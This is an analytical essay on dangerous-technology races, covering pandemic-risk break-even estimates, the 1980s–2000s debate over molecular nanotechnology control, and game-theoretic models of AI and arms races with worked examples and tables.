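Both groups estimate that the extra chance of dying is far below the break-even point. So if engineered pandemics kill many people but civilisation recovers, science should continue, even though the experts expect the equivalent of an extra COVID-19 every two and a half years.

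Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything people might have enjoyed later. Using the experts' figures, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who values the long-run future at more than a few hundred years of present world welfare, which is not a demanding condition. The threshold rises to tens of thousands of years with the superforecasters' figures.

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from unrelated causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, 0.14% by 2100 against 0.01% among the least worried. This looks like general pessimism, and pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. However, the tournament's organisers later reported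 that its superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and its experts at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were therefore further off than the experts on AI progress, which matters here because AI may help unskilled people make a pathogen.

Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that a pause would come too late, because scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% and 50% again gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concludes that funders should generally promote scientific progress and work separately on reducing the risks.

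He acknowledges that a 6% chance could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough, but does not work out how large. A rough calculation from his figures, ignoring any reduction in extinction risk from faster science, suggests that a pause would be worthwhile if the long-run future were worth more than about 2,000 to 9,000 years of present welfare. Many people who expect humanity to survive for a long time would value it more highly. The case for faster science is therefore less secure than "94% likely to be good" suggests.

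A much smaller risk can justify a narrow restriction than a general pause. Suppose that withholding a few lines of research sacrificed only a hundredth of the benefits of a year of science, but still delayed the time of perils by a year. In the parent's calculation, the break-even risk would fall from 0.19% to about 0.002%. Superforecasters expect roughly that much risk and experts expect twenty times as much, so the restriction would be about neutral on the superforecasters' estimate and clearly worthwhile on the experts', before counting extinction. The year's delay is doubtful, however. It is plausible for mirror bacteria, which only a few laboratories could attempt to make, but much less so for a result like the H5N1 mutations, which two teams found at about the same time.

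## The debate over molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is an older and more speculative danger than mirror bacteria, but people also began to debate it before anyone could create it. In the 1980s, its first advocates were comparing ways to control it, and the most prominent of them rejected parity between rival research groups.

### The imagined technology

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day build things by arranging individual atoms. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) imagined doing this with "assemblers", microscopic programmable machines that would hold molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where a design required. Given instructions, energy and common materials, these machines could make almost anything, including more assemblers.

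The machines' ability to copy themselves matters because atoms are so small. Ten kilograms of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms, and one machine placing a million atoms a second would need about 16 trillion years to place them all. Finishing in an hour would take about 140 quadrillion such machines. The obvious way to get that many is to have the machines build copies of themselves.

Drexler expected weapons made this way to be cheap, because the machines would need little labour and no rare materials. They would be quick to make, because a small stock of assemblers could double repeatedly and become abundant within days. Engineers could design weapons on computers in advance and build them as soon as the first assemblers worked. The weapons would also be easy to hide. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants, whereas a dangerous self-copying machine could be a speck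 made of ordinary elements. Drexler also feared an accident that would harm everyone, in which escaped machines spread like pollen and destroyed living things, which became known as the "gray goo" problem.

Drexler later changed the design. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he wrote that tiny self-copying machines were unnecessary and would be complex and inefficient. He instead expected "nanofactories" of desktop size or larger. A 10-kilogram factory would make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less, mostly for the price of raw materials, perhaps a dollar a kilogram. This design makes gray goo much less likely, but it does less to prevent an arms race, because a factory that can make another factory still allows production to double.

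Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. Drexler replied that Smalley had refuted only ideas from the popular press. A National Research Council committee reviewed the technical case in 2006. By Drexler's account, it found that speeds and error rates could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence.

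Laboratories have recently taken early steps. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface and joined them into short chains. Researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), added carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removed silicon atoms from it. AI is also starting to help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system that uses it to move individual molecules. But this work is still far from mass production. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) lists unsolved problems of power and control, and predicts that high speed will come mainly from running many tools in parallel.

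### Drexler's choice of a lead

Drexler thought dangerous self-copying machines would be much easier to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a period of danger however well people prepared.

Eric Drexler considered several ways to stop the research and thought each would fail. If some researchers gave it up, others would continue. If the democracies banned it, a more repressive state might take the lead. He thought such a ban would be more dangerous for the democracies than giving up nuclear weapons, which can destroy a country but are of little use for governing one. An aggressor with assemblers could fill a conquered country with tiny surveillance devices and would not need its people's labour.

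A worldwide ban looked better to Drexler, but he saw no natural place to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, profitable steps. He also argued that inspectors could not be sure that no laboratory was close to a breakthrough, and that imposing a ban by force would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons. He did want activists to delay particular dangers until defences were ready, which is close to what Bostrom later called differential technological development.

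He also rejected an all-out secret effort by the democracies. Too many people would have to work on it for too long, so the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could.

Drexler thought a balance between rivals would be too fragile. In the past, a country could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with assemblers, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". The two sides could avoid a gap by developing the technology together. Drexler took this idea seriously because the Americans and Soviets had already flown a joint space mission, and because verifying a ban would require just as much access to each other's laboratories. But he compared the result to two gunmen with weapons drawn, who have equal power but can each win by shooting first. Joint development would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

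Drexler's own plan was for the democracies to keep a lead large enough to let them be careful. They would use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous machines much as white blood cells hunt germs. He reasoned that if automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead could allow a million years' worth of design work on shields.

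Meanwhile, the leader would restrict the technology without withholding its benefits. It would give the public assemblers that could make only approved products. Researchers would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. These laboratories would burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. The leader could also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler thought such measures could delay determined rivals but not stop them indefinitely.

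The plan has an advantage over parity, because a leader with no close rival has less reason to cut corners, but it requires everyone else to trust the leader. Drexler expected the leader to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and to use it to stop opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. He also wanted the leader to reassure rivals by being open, inviting their cooperation and leaving their governments in control of their own territory. These aims conflict, because a rival that believes it is about to lose the ability to resist has much the same reason to attack whether it learns of the programme from spies or from a public invitation to take part.

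### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Drexler's plan relies on some secrecy. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz advised the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Kantrowitz thought that secrecy usually weakens the country that practises it. In "The Weapon of Openness", Kantrowitz (1989) accepted that openness also strengthens rivals, but argued that an open society gains more than they do in a long peacetime competition.

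Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to protect. In open science a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal, but in a secret project the critic has to win a political fight inside the organisation, often against the people who made the mistake. This matters most for large advances, which depend on unexpected ideas and many corrections.

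The other reason is corruption. Officials can use secrecy to hide waste or defeat a rival agency, and colleagues who see them succeed will do the same. But the habit takes time to spread, so Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency. He thought the people recruited by the scientific organisations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War would not have tolerated such abuses. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and corrupt secrecy system.

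Kantrowitz thought it right to keep some things secret, such as the positions of submarines and the designs of the decoys that missiles carry. He proposed running cheap, open research programmes, with no access to secrets, alongside the secret ones. He pointed to cryptography, where the US National Security Agency had complained that a handful of academics might alert other countries to weaknesses in those countries' own codes. If that was true, he argued, a small open programme could find things that large secret agencies abroad had missed, and American agencies might be missing such things too. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* reports that he also supported sharing research on missile defence with the Soviet Union, though not operating details.

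The Soviet germ-weapons programme fits his account of corruption, since officials gave even Gorbachev a misleading history of it. But he has little evidence that secret organisations generally get worse over time, and he told Reason that he would like to know the history of secrecy better. His main historical argument is that open societies led the Industrial Revolution, but they differed from other societies in many ways besides openness. There are also counterexamples. The British agency GCHQ discovered public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did, although it and its predecessor had worked in secret for half a century. Private companies also develop products in secret without obviously decaying, perhaps because customers punish their mistakes.

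A more serious problem with this comparison is that Kantrowitz was writing about competition between states. A state that publishes its research may gain more than its rival does, but publication may also help small groups that could never have done the research themselves. Openness can still help prevent domination by showing rivals what the leader is doing and narrowing its lead, but it makes misuse easier. Kantrowitz's distinction between general principles and working designs helps only when the principles alone are not enough to build the weapon.

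### Joy and Kurzweil on relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was mainly concerned about the danger from small groups. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier weapons technologies because their products can copy themselves and because people will need only knowledge to misuse them, not rare materials or large facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

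Joy thought that Drexler's shields would be as dangerous as the machines they were meant to stop. A shield able to destroy anything that copied itself might attack living things, just as an immune system can attack the body it protects. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. People would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He admitted that it would be hard to verify that people had stopped, because companies would do most of the work for ordinary commercial reasons. Verification would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy, and scientists willing to report violations even if they suffered for it.

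He took as his model Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, calling it a "shining example". That decision supports a narrower conclusion than his, since Nixon gave up weapons he thought the United States did not need, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme anyway. A country that gave up nanotechnology would lose valuable products and, if the technology worked as Drexler expected, might be unable to defend itself against a country that secretly kept developing it.

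Joy had been alarmed partly by the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his reply, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single programme to stop. He also argued that a broad ban would sacrifice medical treatments and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* similarly warns that rules too strict for legitimate work encourage people to evade them.

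Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Machines that could copy themselves elsewhere would have to get their instructions from a secure central computer rather than carry them. This would be a good safeguard against accidents, since an escaped machine could not reproduce. But it would not stop anyone from deliberately building a machine without it, and whoever controlled the central computer would hold considerable power.

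Kurzweil argued that defences could keep up, citing computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but expected people to respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat. The comparison is still weak, because low average damage is reassuring only if no single failure is ruinous, and a destroyed ecosystem could not be restored from a backup as a computer can.

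His claim about underground work is also too general. Under a ban, only those who ignore it continue the research, but they must work without open funding, ordinary suppliers or large teams. These limits hinder them seriously if the technology takes thousands of engineers, but only slightly if a few people can copy a published design. A ban on assembler research would therefore do the most good before anyone had built an assembler.

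Joy thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, but they did not arrive, and no policy of relinquishment explains why. Much of the reason is probably technical difficulty, though Drexler says that the American government's nanotechnology programme, launched in 2001, refused to fund the idea because officials were embarrassed by popular stories about swarms of runaway machines. If he is right, embarrassment slowed the research more than any warning did.

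### The argument that equals would be unstable

Drexler dismissed a balance of power in one paragraph. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worked out the objection in detail in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He expected several countries to reach the technology at about the same time, because companies and universities in many places were already working towards it. He therefore thought rough parity was likely and that it would end in war.

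He argues that if machines could copy themselves in 15 minutes, a country might go from a small stock to an arsenal limited only by its materials and energy in about a day. Each generation of copying that a rival fell behind would leave it with half as many weapons as the leader, so no country could safely start second. Once both sides had built up their arsenals, their machines would be mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit, within easy reach of each other. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the other force before it could respond.

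Exact equality would not last either. A country with slightly worse technology would be tempted to build up first and in secret. An established power that noticed a challenger catching up would be tempted to attack while it was still ahead, as in power transition theory. Neither could be sure how strong the other was, because the weapons would be new, hidden and untested in war.

In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that nuclear deterrence and countries' dependence on one another for trade had prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. Countries able to make everything they needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms. They could also produce weapons overnight, so none would know how strong its neighbours might soon be. Many more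 countries could have these weapons than have nuclear ones, and rival groups within a country could have them too.

A war could follow even without hostile governments. In a scenario from a book Drexler co-wrote, Japan, Europe and the United States are allies, but their companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Military planners then find many ways a country with better technology could safely disarm the others, and each side begins preparing to strike first.

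### How well the premises hold up

The speed of production matters most. Suppose two equal rivals can each double their stock of factories every T days, and one starts d days before the other. Until materials or energy run out, the early starter will have 2^(d/T) times as many factories as its rival. The table shows the effect of a one-day lead.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-day lead | Time to grow from 10 kilograms to a million tonnes |
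|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 million to 1 | just over a day |
| 1 day | 2 to 1 | 27 days |
| 1 week | 1.10 to 1 | 6 months |
| 1 month | 1.02 to 1 | 2.2 years |

Drexler's remark that a day's lead could be fatal is plausible if stocks double in a day or less. If they take a month to double, a day's lead hardly matters, and rivals have time to notice a build-up and respond. Nobody knows which doubling time is closer to the truth. Gubrud himself expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities.

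Energy would also limit a large build-up. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes roughly 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If making a kilogram of weapons took as much, a million tonnes, about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers, would need more electricity than the United States generates in a day. Supplying that in a day would take about 16,000 square kilometres of solar panels, which satellites would easily see. Energy would limit small weapons far less. At the same rate, making a billion devices weighing a milligram each, or one tonne in total, would take less electricity than an American household uses in a year and a half. Gubrud also describes insect-sized machines that slip into a country and disable its weapons. That threat seems harder to detect than a giant arsenal, and it does not depend on such rapid growth.

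Treder acknowledged that secret, untested arsenals could make rivals either more cautious or more aggressive. Such arsenals encourage races, as the fear of a German atomic bomb showed during the Second World War. But starting a war requires more confidence than joining a race. Gubrud mocked American planners for assuming that their futuristic weapons would "work without a hitch". A country attempting a disarming strike would have to make the same assumption. Doubt about whether untested weapons will work should therefore discourage leaders from deliberately striking first, at least if they are not already convinced that war is coming.

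The advantage of striking first depends on whether the victim could still retaliate. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. About ten would survive on average, enough to destroy several cities. Even at 99.9%, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one survived, assuming each warhead's fate was independent of the others'. But if tiny sabotage devices exploited a flaw shared by all the warheads, they might disable them all at once. Gubrud thought that masses of small sensors could make it impossible to hide missile submarines. He also thought that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced, and that a country that lagged behind could preserve its deterrent by building more weapons and hiding them better. His account implies that parity becomes most dangerous late in the technology's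 development.

Treder's economic premise is the weakest. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other, while the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other during the Cold War despite trading little. Dependence can even be a reason to attack. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because the United States had cut off its oil. Self-sufficient countries would have less to gain from peace, but also less need to seize foreign oilfields. Gubrud, however, expected them to compete for the oceans and space, where cheap machines would open up resources that nobody clearly owned.

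### What Gubrud and Treder proposed instead

Gubrud and Drexler both rejected parity, but Gubrud did not want the democracies to seek a lead. He thought that no country was ever likely to get far enough ahead, and that fear of a rival doing so was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. He proposed that countries agree not to build large arsenals and to let one another install monitoring equipment on their territory. This would work better against the fast build-up he described, which would be large and visible, than against hidden sabotage. Like the fallback in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, it would also give countries some warning if one of them began to arm.

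He did not expect such agreements to survive a serious crisis if countries kept threatening one another. In the long run he wanted a single international security system, with countries keeping their own local laws. He recognised that a world government could become a tyranny, but did not say how to prevent this. He had argued that nuclear weapons might stabilise a confrontation between countries with nanotechnology, but he still urged complete nuclear disarmament because he considered the existing risk of nuclear war inexcusable when the major powers had so little to fight about.

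Treder ruled out relinquishment, which he thought was probably impossible and would give up immense benefits. He also ruled out waiting to see what happened. He had no finished alternative, but his organisation had listed thirty studies it wanted done as soon as possible.

Gubrud thought the best time to set up controls was before any confrontation, when countries had little to fear from inspection. He also saw that this is when the public is least worried about war and least likely to demand controls. He thought the most important step available in 1997 was a treaty against putting or testing any destructive device in orbit, because he expected a first strike to be most advantageous in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

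## Mathematical models of risky technology races

Drexler and Gubrud both expected close rivals to take dangerous risks, but neither worked out how the danger changes with the number of rivals or the size of the gap between them. Economists and political scientists have since tried to do so with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They write down what each competitor can do and what it wants, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own. The resulting percentages depend on invented units and are not forecasts, but they show which assumptions make a close race dangerous.

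### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though their model fits any technology where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

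μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. If μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams adds twice as much to the score. If μ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the team that takes the most risk wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all the risk in the model comes from competition.

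The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to the real situation in AI, since a laboratory knows its resources but not how hard the problem is. The teams then have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

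se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team instead knows only its own capability, x, it expects to win with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are less capable. The same reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams choose to be more careful, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

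Finally, suppose that all capabilities are public. Only the two most capable teams matter, and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when

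s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because if it were any safer, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. If Δ is at least e, the leader chooses complete safety. At exact parity Δ is 0, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

The table shows the overall risk of disaster when μ is 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

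| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

For two teams with an enmity of 1, the safety level s is 2/(1 × 2), or 1, if neither team knows any capabilities, so there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability x, s is x/2. The winner's average capability is 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3, or about 33%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. Average safety is then 7/12, so the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

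With five teams the average lead shrinks to 1/3, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams racing alone. In the earlier calculation for n groups, each additional group added its own chance of disaster. Here only the winner can cause a disaster, so additional teams raise the risk only by making the winner less careful. Both effects could occur in a real race.

Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

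Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest sometimes keeping capabilities secret, though they admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Their support for secrecy seems to contradict Bohr and Kantrowitz, who wanted rivals to be more open, but the model does not test the main benefit Bohr expected from openness. Teams in the model can use what they learn only to decide how careful to be. They cannot agree to take precautions and then check that the others are doing so.

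### Adding luck, and the loser's mistakes

In the basic model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made victory partly random in a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

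where m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one drops all its precautions, which raises its score by 1. Its chance of winning goes from 50% to 52% if m is 0.1, to 73% if m is 1, and to over 99% if m is 5. There is little reason to cut corners when luck mostly decides the outcome.

Higher decisiveness usually means more risk, and it changes the effect of openness. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut more corners. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private if decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous if it is higher. The worst results for parity in the basic model therefore depend on the assumption that even a small advantage almost guarantees winning.

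Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range was much narrower and American spending was about to rise sharply. This fits their account, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to spend more.

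Their other examples include the supposed missile gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and American planners, believing they were behind, sped up. The researchers argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. But it was hiding weakness, and a weak state may fear that revealing this would invite pressure or attack.

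They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Each state's precautions then slow only itself, but it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose nobody knows any capability and the state with the higher score is sure to win. With the same enmity and range of capabilities as in their main example, their formula gives a 20% risk if only the winner's safety counts, and 56% if both states' safety counts equally. This version is closer to germ-weapons research, in which a laboratory can have a leak whether or not it is ahead.

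### When catching up makes a race safer

Both models fix each competitor's capability at the start, so nobody can wait and learn how to use the technology more safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gain knowledge over time, partly by chance, and decide at each stage whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. If it reaches the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

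In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, while deploying a version one level below that has a 1% chance. A lagging state at the lowest level has no weaker version to deploy, so it must accept the 11% risk or wait. If it moves up a level, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk.

A lagging state deploys the technology before it is safe if it is hostile enough to dread losing and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up with the leader. A laggard that is less hostile or has little chance of winning prefers to wait. Catching up then raises the risk, because it leads the laggard to deploy the technology instead of waiting. If enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

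Parity looks better here than in the basic model partly because a laggard that catches up also learns how to avoid accidents. A state that stole a design without learning its hazards might become more competitive but no safer. The laggard's recklessness also matters more here, because in the basic model with public capabilities the laggard always loses, so its technology never causes a disaster.

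With three states, a single leader and two laggards are safest if enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is weak. A three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and their technology is effective. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid deploying their most powerful versions if doing so has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, the states deploy these versions at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further safety improvements then lower it.

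Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as general advice to widen or close gaps between great powers, and think that reducing enmity may be more effective. They also assume that competitors always settle on the safest equilibrium. Real rivals may not, so the true risk could be higher.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

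A leader might also persuade a laggard not to race at all. Stafford and Trager explain the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a model in which two states fund research that brings useful discoveries but sometimes causes failures that harm both. At some unknown point, one state will make a discovery that gives it a lasting advantage over the other.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, both start racing again. The laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to make the final breakthrough first. Fewer failures occur because only one state is experimenting.

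If ordinary discoveries are not very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a bargain or simply give up. If they are more valuable, it will keep doing research even when it has almost no chance of winning. A bargain may then work only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, and only if the final prize matters a great deal. In one example with a valuable final prize:

- If the laggard is one step behind, it refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
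- If it is two steps behind, both sides accept.
- If it is three or more steps behind, the leader refuses, because it no longer fears the laggard enough to share its discoveries.

Lowering the stakes makes this bargain harder to reach. In the model, cutting the penalty for losing the final prize to a quarter left no gap at which a bargain was possible, because the leader had too little to lose from a race. A bargain can also be impossible when ordinary discoveries are very valuable, because both sides then want to pursue them.

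The leader can pay the laggard in cash to stop its research, and in some cases this works. But a laggard that stops falls further behind, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money from the start. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard can still threaten to race, so the leader has a reason to honour the deal.

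The bargain can hold even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. This is more likely if the breakthrough is far off, or if failures are frequent or costly, because cheating then benefits the laggard less.

The laggard must stay close enough to threaten the leader, but under the bargain the leader still makes the final breakthrough alone. A laggard that mainly fears domination would be agreeing to the outcome it fears in exchange for benefits along the way. That may be better than losing a race, but it does not provide the protection that advocates of parity want.

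### Whether more rivals help

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two can be the worst number of competitors. In the model, each competitor chooses how strictly to limit its own technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful and improve the competitor's chance of winning a contest. But if any competitor's limits are too loose, everyone suffers a catastrophe, and nobody knows the threshold in advance.

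A competitor with stricter safety limits than its rivals gains by loosening them to match, because its rivals' technology already exposes it to the risk. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore have the same limits, and the one most eager to win determines how loose they are. When there are more competitors, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the competitor that causes it. The temptation to loosen limits is therefore strongest when there are only two competitors, provided that no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

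Suppose two competitors each consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. If a competitor can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 57% by making its limits 10% looser than its rival's, the best equilibrium has about a 7% chance of catastrophe. With five competitors, the chance is below 5%. But if the same loosening raises the chance of winning to 95%, the risk with two competitors is 42%. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone drops their limits completely, because nobody can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

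Polborn mentions the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models, but does not model one. The results suggest that a pause would have to include the competitor most eager to win. If that competitor kept its loose limits, the others would weaken their own position without removing the danger.

A later model that Polborn developed with two colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects that reaching the goal would, on average, leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026)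 that a catastrophe would hit these firms whether they took part or not, so they might as well try to win.

The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about resources. In the 2025 model, a new competitor only reduces the others' chances of winning, whereas in the 2026 model it also leaves each of them with fewer resources. Adding a third laboratory to two existing ones could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether it brings its own staff and equipment or draws them from the others.

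In the 2026 model, limiting firms' resources can also increase the risk. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can also cause its rivals to slow down. In the 2025 model, by contrast, one competitor's restraint has no effect unless others change their behaviour.

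Competition may even cause too much delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but sometimes hold back so that a rival takes the risk of testing the technology.

### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

In the basic model, the most hostile teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous shared loss may not affect the decision to race. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a technology with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and deploying it first would carry the same 10% chance. Holding back would not reduce the danger, so the decision depends only on who gets the prize. The loss would affect the decision if holding back made a catastrophe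 less likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause to develop AI safely or race. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A safe victory is worth 1. In the paper's harshest case, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The table applies the paper's formulas to states that can predict the outcome of the race fairly well. In the unequal case, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states took the same precautions.

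| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader of two unequal states | any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard of two unequal states | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Two equal states will race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other. Greater uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier. If the uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

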